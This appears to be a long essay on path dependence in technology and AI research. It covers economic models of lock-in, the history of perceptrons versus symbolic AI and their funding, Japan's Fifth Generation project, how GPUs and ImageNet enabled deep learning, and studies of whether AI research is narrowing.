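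Britain's experience makes it harder to believe that the world missed a much better reactor, but it isn't a fair test. Several consortia built differing versions of the early reactors on different sites, which reduced the savings from building one design repeatedly, and no gas-cooled design received as much development as light water. If technologies improve with use, the losing ones will look bad partly because they were used less. Liebowitz and Margolis use the electric car to make this point against their opponents. Nobody can say how good its batteries would be if manufacturers had built electric cars since 1900, so nobody can prove or refute the claim that the petrol engine was a mistake.

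So the Navy's head start probably decided which reactor won, but it remains unproven that this did any harm. Even on Cowan's view of the engineering, the choice looks like an honest mistake that would have been hard to avoid, because the early buyers had little operating experience with any design. Cowan later modelled such choices between technologies of unknown merit. With each trial, a technology improves and people learn how good it is, so private buyers may settle on one before the others have had enough trials. A planner who counted the value of that information to everyone could avoid this by paying for more experiments.

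### When markets choose the wrong direction of research

In Arthur's model, adopters choose among technologies that improve simply through use. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) instead models the researchers who improve them. Scientants can work on either of two technologies and choose the one they expect to earn more from. Past advances in a technology make further advances in it easier, and a number called δ (delta) measures how strongly. But as a technology improves, what it produces becomes cheaper, so the next improvement earns less. This effect is weak when the two technologies are close substitutes, because customers then buy more of the cheaper product. A second number, σ (sigma), measures how easily one technology can replace the other.

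Research ends up entirely in one technology only if δ × σ is greater than 1. Otherwise scientists move towards whichever technology has fallen behind, and an early lead fades. Acemoglu's estimates put the product at about 0.4 for industrial automation, 0.1 or less for medical research, and between a third and a half for clean and fossil-fuel car technology. All three are well below 1, so early leads had lasting but limited effects, and none of these fields was heading for the complete lock-in of Arthur's model.

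Markets can get the direction of technology wrong even without lock-in. Companies ignore harm to outsiders and put too much research into products with high profit margins. Acemoglu compares the mix of technologies the market produces with the mix that would be best for society.

| Technologies compared | Best ratio of the first to the second, as a share of the market's ratio | Estimated loss of welfare |
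|---|---|---|
| Automation and tools that help workers | about 0.8 | about 1% |
| Cures and prevention | 0.43 to 0.45 | 5 to 6% of health care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel and clean car technology | 0.44 to 0.57 | 2 to 3% |

In medicine, the market's error comes from a difference in profit margins, which Acemoglu estimates at 170 percent of cost for firms that specialise in cures and 46 percent for those that specialise in prevention. In the other two fields, it comes from harm to outsiders, because workers lose good jobs or fuel emissions damage the climate. Path dependence makes the error larger. When profit margins are equal, the best ratio divided by the market's ratio is (1 − τ) raised to the power σ / (1 − δσ), where τ (tau) is the size of the outside harm. For automation, τ is 0.07, which gives 0.93 to the power 2.8, or 0.82, so the best ratio is 18 percent below the market's. Without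 path dependence, the gap would be about 12 percent.

Acemoglu urges a lot of caution about these numbers, especially the estimates of outside harm and profit margins. The results depend heavily on whose harm is counted. The car figures include only climate damage to the United States. If damage to the rest of the world is added, the best policy in the model includes almost no fossil-fuel research.

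Nobody has estimated δ and σ for rival approaches to AGI, and the evidence from the three fields may be too reassuring. Two systems that could each do most intellectual work would be much closer substitutes than a petrol car and an electric one. If δ were 0.2, about what Acemoglu finds for automation and cars, research would collapse into a single approach once σ passed 5, and a σ that high is quite possible for products that do the same job.

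Acemoglu also describes distortions that are harder to measure. Researchers may all pursue the kind of breakthrough that earns the most prestige, or come to believe that only one path is feasible. Acemoglu's example is AI, where the ambition to match humans at one task after another may have drawn effort towards automation and away from tools that make workers more productive. A government can tax pollution without knowing which engine will turn out best, but to correct a research fad it would have to know that the popular approach is overrated, a judgement governments have often got wrong.

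Another problem is that research is not diverse enough. Kortum's *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012) introduces an earlier model of Acemoglu's by asking why we don't have better electric cars by now. Suppose an engineer improves a car battery twenty years before electric cars can compete with petrol ones. By the time anyone buys electric cars, other engineers will have improved the battery further and will collect most of the profit. Companies therefore concentrate on the technology that sells today, and society has no developed alternative when conditions change. In Acemoglu's model, researchers who follow their own interests instead of profit partly make up for this lack of diversity.

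### From products to research

In a research field, the adopters are the people who decide what to work on next, such as a student choosing a thesis or a company planning its next system. Their payoff is the result, job or product they hope to get from the work. It rises with the number of earlier adopters, because earlier researchers leave behind methods, trained colleagues and, in AI, chips and software that suit their approach. Grants, prizes and free computing time are the subsidies. A student who would like to work on whole brain emulation but expects far better jobs in language models is like the adopter who prefers a technology that is 100 behind. A grant that covers the cost of the project will not be enough, because it does not make up for the worse career.

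Arthur's model fits AI least well on the size of the adopters. Arthur assumes many equal adopters, none of whom can change the outcome alone. In AI, a few companies make the largest decisions, and one of them could have as much effect as hundreds of adopters by moving its staff and money to another approach. The outcome therefore depends less on chance than it does in the model, and more on what those companies decide. They also plan ahead and try to influence one another, which Arthur deliberately left out.

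Researchers also have a reason to avoid the most popular approach. The thousandth person to work on language models will find fewer easy discoveries than the tenth, and someone who expects language models to stall can hope for more credit by working on something else. Sutton's new company is an example. Arthur notes that if the gains from adoption run out, two technologies may share the market instead of one taking all of it.

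Knowledge also spreads between approaches to AGI much more easily than between keyboard layouts. Acemoglu's model can include this spillover. If δ is 0.2, a technology's own past advances have a weight of 0.6 in producing new ones, and its rival's advances have a weight of 0.4. A lead for language models therefore also helps world models, which use many of the same training methods, but it helps whole brain emulation much less.

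A keyboard layout works as long as people learn it, but an approach to AGI may fail even if many researchers adopt it and subsidies pay for their work.

Finally, Arthur's contest has no end date, but a contest between paths to AGI would end when AGI arrived. In the worked example, a technology that leads by 15 adoptions has not locked anyone in and might still lose in the long run. But if the contest ended within the next 14 adoptions, its rival could not catch up.

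## Did funding decide which approach to AI won?

Symbolic AI pushed neural networks aside in the 1960s, but neural networks overtook it in the 2010s. In Arthur's model, an early subsidy can decide which technology wins, and the American military gave symbolic AI a large one. The history of the two approaches is therefore a useful test of whether early funding decides the winner, although it is only one case.

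### The perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory to build it. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the demonstration Rosenblatt gave the press that July, using a $2 million IBM 704 computer to simulate the machine. The simulation was given 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

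The finished machine had a grid of 400 sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. Each intermediate unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. Each output unit multiplied the signals from the intermediate units by adjustable weights, added them up, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, a learning rule changed the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could do a task, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

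For some tasks no such setting exists. One is exclusive-or, in which an output unit with two inputs should switch on when exactly one of them is on. Suppose its weights are w1 and w2 and its threshold is t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w1 and w2 must each be greater than t. But then w1 + w2 is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

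One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. If the other weights are 1 and the output threshold is 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1, which switches the output on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

An engineer can choose these weights by hand, but in the 1960s nobody working on neural networks had an efficient rule for learning weights in more than one layer. Rosenblatt listed this as an unsolved problem in 1962. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and another at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on it for years. One obstacle was that their units were either fully on or fully off. A small change in a weight usually made no difference to the output, so it didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation, which others later brought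 to the field, uses units whose output changes smoothly.

By about 1966 both groups had given up. Widrow found that the learning rule for a single layer worked very well in antennas and telephone equipment, and engineers later built it into modems. The SRI group began work on a mobile robot called Shakey and adopted symbolic AI. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

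### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with one layer of adjustable weights. They required each intermediate unit to take input from only a small part of an image, since the point of such a network is to combine many simple local observations. They proved that some tasks can't be done within this limit. To tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even, at least one unit must take input from the entire image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, some units need input from more points as the image grows, and on a 100 by 100 grid they need many hundreds each. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily, by counting the points or by following a dark region from point to point.

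None of this applied to networks that could learn in several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about those, and added that somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people also can't tell at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, and that perceptron researchers had never regarded the single-layer machine as more than a first step. Block was right about the limits of the proofs, but he had no method for training deeper networks, so he was asking funders to trust that such networks could be made to work.

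Widrow and the SRI group had left neural network research about three years before the book appeared, so the dates don't fit well with the popular story that the book killed the field. But Minsky had been making some of the same criticisms in print and at conferences since the early 1960s, so the arguments may have done damage before the book came out. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, accepted that the book had demonstrated much less than readers took from it, and said that more than half of it described things perceptrons could do.

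In a later article, Olazaran attributes the official version of the debate, in which a proof about one kind of neural network counted against all of them, to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. The thesis gives examples. In 1963 the main collection of early AI papers left out neural networks because its editors thought progress there was "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, listed the absence of a specific competing theory as evidence for their own, though by then there was little competition partly because the field had stopped supporting it.

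Olazaran makes a good case that the winners wrote the history, but a weaker one that they won for social reasons. The thesis starts from a school of sociology which holds that technical superiority is the result of a scientific controversy, and so can't explain how the controversy ended. Starting from that premise, Olazaran could not have concluded that symbolic AI won because it worked better at the time. Olazaran's own interviews suggest this was at least part of the explanation. Widrow said he stopped because he could not imagine any way to train several layers, and Charles Rosen of SRI recalled that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time".

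### Who had the money

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research in 1962. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the office turned AI from a collection of small projects into a large and prominent field. Project MAC, ARPA's main programme at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. For ten years from 1964, ARPA provided about 75 percent of American funding for AI, and the main recipients worked on symbolic AI.

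Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer when ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or millions. By those figures, MIT's AI researchers received at least fifteen times as much as a typical Navy grant. But Richard O'Brien, who headed biological sciences at Cornell, said after Rosenblatt's death that Rosenblatt had until recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The two recollections are hard to reconcile, though O'Brien may have been including grants for Rosenblatt's other work, such as experiments on memory in rats. If he meant perceptrons alone, the gap between Rosenblatt's funding and MIT's was much smaller than people usually suppose.

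Both sides knew they were competing for funds. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines, and that at that point he and Papert began to work out what such machines could do. Papert wrote that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort wasted on misleading applications of neural networks.

ARPA's money also bought computers, which few other groups could afford. The SRI group had no computer for simulating its networks until 1964. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ARPA supported well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or requiring particular results. Those groups trained students who shared a programming language, LISP, that suited symbolic AI. When SRI switched to symbolic AI, it hired one of Minsky's former students to teach its staff LISP, and then spent up to two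 years persuading ARPA to fund the robot. This resembles Arthur's model, in which a technology that gets far enough ahead is adopted even by people who preferred the other one.

Symbolic AI also kept growing after its funding became less generous. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. But membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 that year to about 3,500 in mid-1978. The society was open to anyone interested in AI, so some of the new members may have worked on something else. A few researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, mostly as a way to study the brain, so symbolic AI never won completely.

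Two officials who had handled the Navy's money doubted that more of it would have saved the perceptron. Marshall Yovits, who funded Rosenblatt's early work, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff called it "too easy an answer" to say that money would have made the difference. Their agency had declined to pay for such a machine, which gave them some motive to think so. But the failures at Stanford and SRI support their view, because the groups there had working machines and capable staff and still lacked a method.

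### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for symbolic AI. Ordinary computers of the time followed a list of instructions one after another. The Fifth Generation computer would use logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given a list of people and their parents, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer could find anyone's grandparents. Many processors would work through the possible inferences at the same time.

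*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at about 100 young engineers. Akarinohon's online reference entry *Fifth Generation Computer* gives just under ¥57 billion for the longer period from 1982 to 1994, but converts it to only $320 million. The yen totals are close, and the dollar totals differ mostly because the sources use different exchange rates, about 130 and 178 yen to the dollar. By either figure, MITI spent far less than the $850 million that Olazaran gives for the plan announced in 1981.

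The project built much of what it had promised. Its research institute, ICOT, reported completing a prototype that combined the main results of the ten years. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel reviewed the work in June 1992. His *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its enormous gains from parallel processing.

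But few people wanted the Fifth Generation computers. Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the project a disastrous failure and reports that demand was weak even after MITI gave the software away. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that the main aim was basic research that would also benefit other countries. This is a reasonable defence of the people who ran the project, but it doesn't show that a government can establish a paradigm by paying for it, because a paradigm has to attract users who are free to choose something else.

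The Fifth Generation project's main competition was the ordinary microprocessor. Manufacturers sold these chips by the million and used the income to make the next ones faster, so a specialised computer could lose its advantage within a few years. According to Akarinohon, the project's budget never reached 1 percent of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research in a year. ARPA's researchers had written their programs for the kind of computer everyone else was buying. MITI tried to replace that kind of computer and change the style of programming at the same time, which was much more expensive.

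The United States and Britain responded to Japan's project with large computing programmes, which Olazaran judges created a good climate for AI research. For a few years, Japan may therefore have drawn more foreign money into symbolic AI than it spent on the field.

MITI later funded neural networks too. Akarinohon mentions a 1990s project with a similar level of funding, but the entry doesn't identify it and the claim needs better support. If the claim is correct, Japan spent a comparable sum on neural networks some twenty years before they became the winning approach, and the spending did not bring about their success.

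### CIFAR, ImageNet and graphics chips

Backpropagation revived neural networks in the late 1980s, but they fell out of favour again in the 1990s. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term research groups, was one of the few organisations that kept supporting them. It had backed Geoffrey Hinton since 1987. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) recounts how Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception in 2004. The programme aimed to learn how the brain interprets what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for ten years, and Yann LeCun was an early member. The programme started a summer school in 2005 with 28 participants.

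CIFAR's programme clearly gave a scattered group of researchers a reason to meet and a way to train students when few others would pay for it. It is hard to use as evidence that a small grant can change history, because the effect of each dollar is unknown. Published accounts of the programme's yearly budget differ about tenfold, and the institute's own history gives no figure.

Hinton's group also needed far more data and computing power than CIFAR could provide. The data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who began assembling a huge collection of labelled images at Princeton in 2007. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that Li first planned to hire students but calculated that they would need more than 18 years. The project became possible when Li discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do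 small tasks for pay. In two years its workers helped label 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Li published the collection, ImageNet, in 2009, but almost nobody noticed. Even a yearly contest to classify a smaller set of the images produced little progress at first. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, a rival method, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

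The computing power came from chips made for video games. Drawing a three-dimensional scene takes many simple calculations that a computer can do at the same time, so Nvidia sold gamers chips with hundreds of small processors. In 2006 the company announced CUDA, software that let programmers use these chips for other work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific computing in mind, and investors disliked the expense. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple, parallel calculations, so the chips suited it extremely well. In 2009, after getting surprisingly good results in speech recognition, Hinton asked Nvidia for a free chip, and the company refused.

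In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever used two Nvidia gaming chips to train a neural network on images from the ImageNet contest. The network, AlexNet, had the correct label among its top five guesses 85 percent of the time, 10 percentage points better than the previous winner. Its design was much like that of the networks LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting. It differed in size, with 60 million adjustable weights compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Within months Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and the two students had formed.

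CIFAR intended to support neural networks, but the two most expensive ingredients of AlexNet, the ImageNet dataset and Nvidia's chips, came from people who were not trying to help that approach. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when the ImageNet project began, and Nvidia was trying to sell more chips.

Someone else might have combined these ingredients soon afterwards. In 2011 a Swiss group including Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics chips. Without CIFAR, deep learning would probably have arrived a few years later at most, though perhaps with different people leading it.

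### Could more money have brought neural networks forward?

Papert claimed in 1988 that the influential new demonstrations of neural networks "could have been done in 1970 with ease". One of them was a network that learned exclusive-or after seeing 2,232 examples. A network that small needs perhaps 100 arithmetic operations for each example, or about 220,000 in total. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used in 1958 could do about 12,000 additions a second, and at that speed would have finished in about 18 seconds. Papert was right about problems of this size. Researchers had enough money and hardware to solve them and lacked only a training method.

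A harder test is TD-Gammon, a program from 1992 that learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. An early version had 198 inputs and 40 intermediate units, which makes roughly 8,000 weights, and played 300,000 games. Suppose a game has about 55 moves and the program considers about 20 possibilities for each. Running the network once takes about two operations per weight, or 16,000. The total is then

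300,000 × 55 × 20 × 16,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹² operations,

before the cost of learning from each move. Later versions had more units or played more games, so 2 × 10¹³ is a fair estimate for the program in its stronger form.

Training AlexNet took far more computation. It ran for five or six days on two chips that could each do at most about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

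| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train TD-Gammon | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 (1950s) | about 12,000 | 53 years | over 1 million years |
| PDP-10, common in AI laboratories around 1970 | roughly 100,000 | 6 years | over 150,000 years |
| Control Data 7600, among the fastest of 1970 | about 10 million | 23 days | 1,600 years |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel, the fastest of late 1993 | 124 billion | 3 minutes | 7 weeks |

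These times assume that a programmer could keep each computer running at its listed speed and that the data would fit in its memory. Both would have been difficult for AlexNet on any of these computers, so AlexNet's times are the more optimistic.

A Control Data 7600 cost about $5 million, or about $500,000 for each million operations a second. If a laboratory replaced the machine after five years, 23 days of its time would have cost about $63,000, excluding electricity and staff. That is more than a typical grant from Denicoff, but about a twelfth of what MIT's AI researchers received from Project MAC each year. So in 1970 an ARPA laboratory could have afforded a neural network that played excellent backgammon, but a researcher with Navy money could not.

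That figure covers only a single successful run by someone who already knows what to do. A real project would have needed many failed runs first. It would also have needed at least two ideas that the field didn't have, backpropagation and a way to learn from a long sequence of moves when the winner is known only at the end. Sutton published the second in 1988. More money in the 1960s would have paid for more people to look for these ideas, and control engineers were already using something close to backpropagation. A better-funded field might have had backpropagation ten or fifteen years before 1986.

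An early success is much less likely to have made neural networks the leading approach. They had successes in the 1990s, including TD-Gammon and LeCun's system for reading handwriting, and still lost ground. According to Understanding AI, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. Researchers turned away because the same methods did badly on larger and more complicated images. These methods would have been even more limited in 1970.

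The last row of the table suggests that a government could have funded AlexNet earlier, though not as early as 1970. Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory owned the Numerical Wind Tunnel, a computer it used to simulate airflow around aircraft. In principle, this machine could have trained AlexNet in 1993, the year after the planned end of the Fifth Generation project. But nobody had millions of labelled photographs, and collecting them before the web was full of pictures would have been enormously expensive. Nobody had good reason to believe that making LeCun's networks a thousand times larger would work so well, either. An official who proposed it would have had to compete with aircraft designers for time on the country's best computer, with only a guess to justify the request.

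Funding changed who worked on each approach, which computers they could use and what their students learned. In the 1960s it probably turned a technical setback for neural networks into a long period of neglect, and the field may have lost a decade or more of ideas as a result. But funding did not give symbolic AI a permanent lead, because that lead depended on computers being too slow for neural networks. Once two gaming chips could train a network with 60 million weights, neural networks won in image recognition despite half a century of work on symbolic methods.

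Spending also produced the hardware, but on a scale that no sponsor of AI research could match. Military and aerospace orders gave the semiconductor industry its start, according to Communications of the ACM, and later customers bought chips for offices, homes and games. ARPA could favour one group of AI researchers over another for about the price of a few computers, but to make AlexNet possible in 1970, it would have had to pay for four decades of progress in chips.

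## What holds AI research to its present approach?

In 2012 neural networks benefited from chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. Nvidia and its competitors now design chips for neural networks, programmers write free software for those chips, and students learn to use both. Each of these makes deep learning more attractive to the next researcher. In Arthur's model, this is how a technology becomes locked in. Some of the forces favour deep learning in general and others favour language models in particular, so researchers may find it much easier to leave language models than deep learning.

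### Chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors no longer improve as quickly as they did during Japan's Fifth Generation project, so chipmakers now specialise. Their AI chips, such as Google's TPU, are extremely fast at one operation, matrix multiplication.

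A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Doing this for many inputs at once means multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices. A chip can do this quickly because it uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, and fetching is the slow part. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations and involves 3 million numbers, including the answer, which is nearly 700 operations per number.

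Hooker's example of an approach that suits these chips badly is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017. Ordinary image recognisers are bad at handling rotated objects and the way parts fit together into a whole. A capsule is a small group of units that together describe a feature, including its orientation and size.

1. Each capsule in one layer multiplies its output by a small table of weights to predict the output of each capsule in the next layer.
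2. Each capsule in the next layer adds up the predictions it receives, giving some more influence than others. A "squashing" function then shrinks the result to a length between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the feature is present.
3. The network compares each prediction with the result and gives more influence to those that agree. It then repeats the second and third steps a few times.

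The original capsule network for reading handwritten digits had 1,152 capsules in one layer and 10 in the next, so it needed 11,520 tables of 8 by 16 weights. Applying one table to an image takes 256 operations and involves 152 numbers, or fewer than two operations per number. Processing 128 images together raises the ratio only to about ten. A chip that can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch a number therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. Hooker, drawing on a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reports that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips (GPUs) and TPUs.

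Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have turned out better than their rivals, and Hooker takes no side, but the chips made it more expensive to find out. Designing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and it made economic sense only if demand would last more than three years. Chipmakers therefore improve their chips for models that already have customers, not for approaches that nobody uses yet. For example, removing unneeded weights from a network brought little benefit on the chips of 2020, but Hooker expected chipmakers to fix this soon because so many people wanted it.

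Standard hardware also holds back some designs modelled on the brain. Real neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, when their inputs change, which saves a lot of energy. Researchers have proposed artificial networks of this kind since the 1990s. According to *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022), these networks never caught on, largely because standard hardware runs them poorly. If brain-like AGI needs spikes, its developers will probably need different chips.

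### Software, skills and benchmarks

Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that machine learning is path dependent because switching to another approach is hard and because the field's past choices were in many ways arbitrary. Their argument depends on both claims, since nobody would lose by staying with the best approach even if switching were hard, and researchers could correct an arbitrary choice if switching were easy.

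Changing approach is hard partly because of software. Free libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow carry out backpropagation automatically and run the result efficiently on GPUs. Someone whose method does not use backpropagation has to write much of the equivalent code from scratch. Symbolic AI used to have a similar advantage. Its languages, LISP and Prolog, were awkward for neural networks, and Hooker dates the first clearly suitable alternative to 1992.

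Researchers' skills and careers also make it harder to switch to another approach. Researchers have learned from long practice how to get neural networks to train well, and they have little of this intuition for other methods. They also have far more published work on neural networks to build on, and new results on neural networks attract more attention than results on other methods.

Fishman and Hancox-Li imagine someone developing a Bayesian method, which weighs possible explanations by their probability, to compete with neural networks at classifying images. The attempt may fail because the idea is bad or because nobody has spent a decade improving the tools for it, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. Every further year of work on neural networks makes the comparison less fair. Language models can now write much of the missing software, which should reduce the work of building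 tools for every approach, but they can't make a method run well on GPUs if it is poorly suited to them.

The claim about arbitrary choices rests partly on benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare methods. Researchers get credit for beating the best score, so they tune a new method carefully, often give it more computing power than earlier methods had, and spend little effort retuning the old ones. Fishman and Hancox-Li point to metric learning, in which a system learns to judge how similar two things are. That field made very little progress in over a decade once the extra computing power is accounted for. In image recognition, transformers overtook convolutional networks, the type LeCun used to read handwriting. But the older networks became competitive again once engineers gave them some of the same improvements.

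Fishman and Hancox-Li draw a broader conclusion than these examples support. Convolutional networks and transformers are both forms of deep learning, trained with backpropagation on the same chips. If the choice between them was arbitrary, that is little evidence that the choice of deep learning was arbitrary too. Luck did play a part in the choice of deep learning, because gaming chips happened to suit it, but symbolic AI still lost even though it had better software and more money for decades.

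### Customers and investors

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a language model has to earn the money back, and the quickest way is usually to improve the model and sell more of it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) reviews economic models of this behaviour. In one, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, companies race to do the research that pays soonest and neglect work whose benefits are larger but come later.

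Some of what investors have funded can be used for other kinds of AI, however. A data centre full of GPUs can also train a world model or an image recogniser. Its owner is committed to methods that run well on GPUs, which include most of deep learning. Companies are committed to language models in particular because they have customers who pay for them, staff who know how to build them and data bought to train them.

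### Is AI research getting narrower?

If these forces are strong, AI papers should be getting more alike. Klinger and colleagues tested this with the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website for research that journals have not yet published. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary. A program grouped the words in the abstracts into topics, and the researchers kept more than 550 of them. They measured diversity in three ways.

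- Balance measures how evenly the work is spread over the topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means less diversity. Four equal topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, but one topic with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 0.52.
- Weitzman diversity measures how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. It is roughly the average difference between two topics picked at random, where popular topics are more likely to come up.

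Two measures of the diversity of AI research, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity, rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. A third, Weitzman diversity, grew mostly in earlier years and then levelled off. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they changed how they selected papers and identified topics. AI research had therefore stopped broadening, but the evidence that it had begun to narrow was weak.

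Companies accounted for about 10 percent of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other fields on the site. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those involving a company were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, online recommendations and the hardware for deep learning. They did less work on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. Their papers averaged about 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and a large gap remained after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year.

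The difference between companies and universities is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them over 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how many papers each produced. Only 5 of their 18 estimates of the effect of being a company were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Narrowness may therefore have as much to do with being at the front of the field as with seeking profit.

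Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether companies caused anyone else to narrow their research. They add that some diversity may be worthless, for example if academics keep using an old method only because they lack the computers for a better one. Another problem is that many of the topics are applications, such as advertising or medical scans, so a field that applied one paradigm to a hundred problems would look diverse on these measures.

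The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the period since then with 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. It counts papers whose automatically extracted keywords include "language model".

| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
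| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 4% | about 8,400 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% | 16,080 |

Language models took a much larger share of the field in three years, and the true share is probably higher, since many papers use them without listing them as a keyword. But the number of other papers nearly doubled over the same period, and an approach can survive with a small share if enough people still work on it. Klinger and colleagues suggest that researchers measure the level of activity below which a topic dies out. That measurement would be more useful here than another measure of diversity.

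Not every older topic has grown. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares papers from 2019 to 2021 with those from 2022 to 2024. The five topics that declined fastest were all in machine learning proper. They included classical statistical inference and learning from graphs, which are networks of linked items. But Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in neural networks for graphs, so these results depend a good deal on how a study defines a topic.

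The clearest sign of narrowing comes from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much vocabulary differed between pairs of papers, using 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, while the similarity among papers in mathematics and physics hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend in computer science to researchers gathering around areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Because the figures cover all of computer science, they may partly reflect the spread of deep learning into fields that had not used it. That would also explain how computer science could be narrowing in 2016 while AI research, on Klinger and colleagues' measures, was still getting broader.

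### Does the approach persist because it works?

A simpler explanation is that researchers use deep learning because it gets better results. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts this, since deep learning can use ever more computing power. Researchers also change methods quickly when they see a reason to. Transformers replaced the previous leading designs in language and vision within a few years, even though many people had built careers on those designs.

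Fishman and Hancox-Li give an example that also supports this view, though they use it to make a different point. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs and then transforms the total. In a real neuron, the branches that receive the inputs transform them before the cell adds them up. Programmers could often copy this by changing one line of code, yet few have done so. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers care about results and not about resembling the brain. The difficulty of switching can't explain this case, because the change required so little work.

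An approach can be locked in even if it currently works best. In Arthur's example of a plainly bad outcome, each new adopter was right to choose the leading technology, because earlier adopters had improved it. Deep learning likewise owes some of its results to the chips, software and skills developed for it. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that the only way to know whether another approach would do better is to invest a similar amount of time and effort in it. Nobody has done this, so deep learning's success shows that it is a good approach but not that it is the best available.

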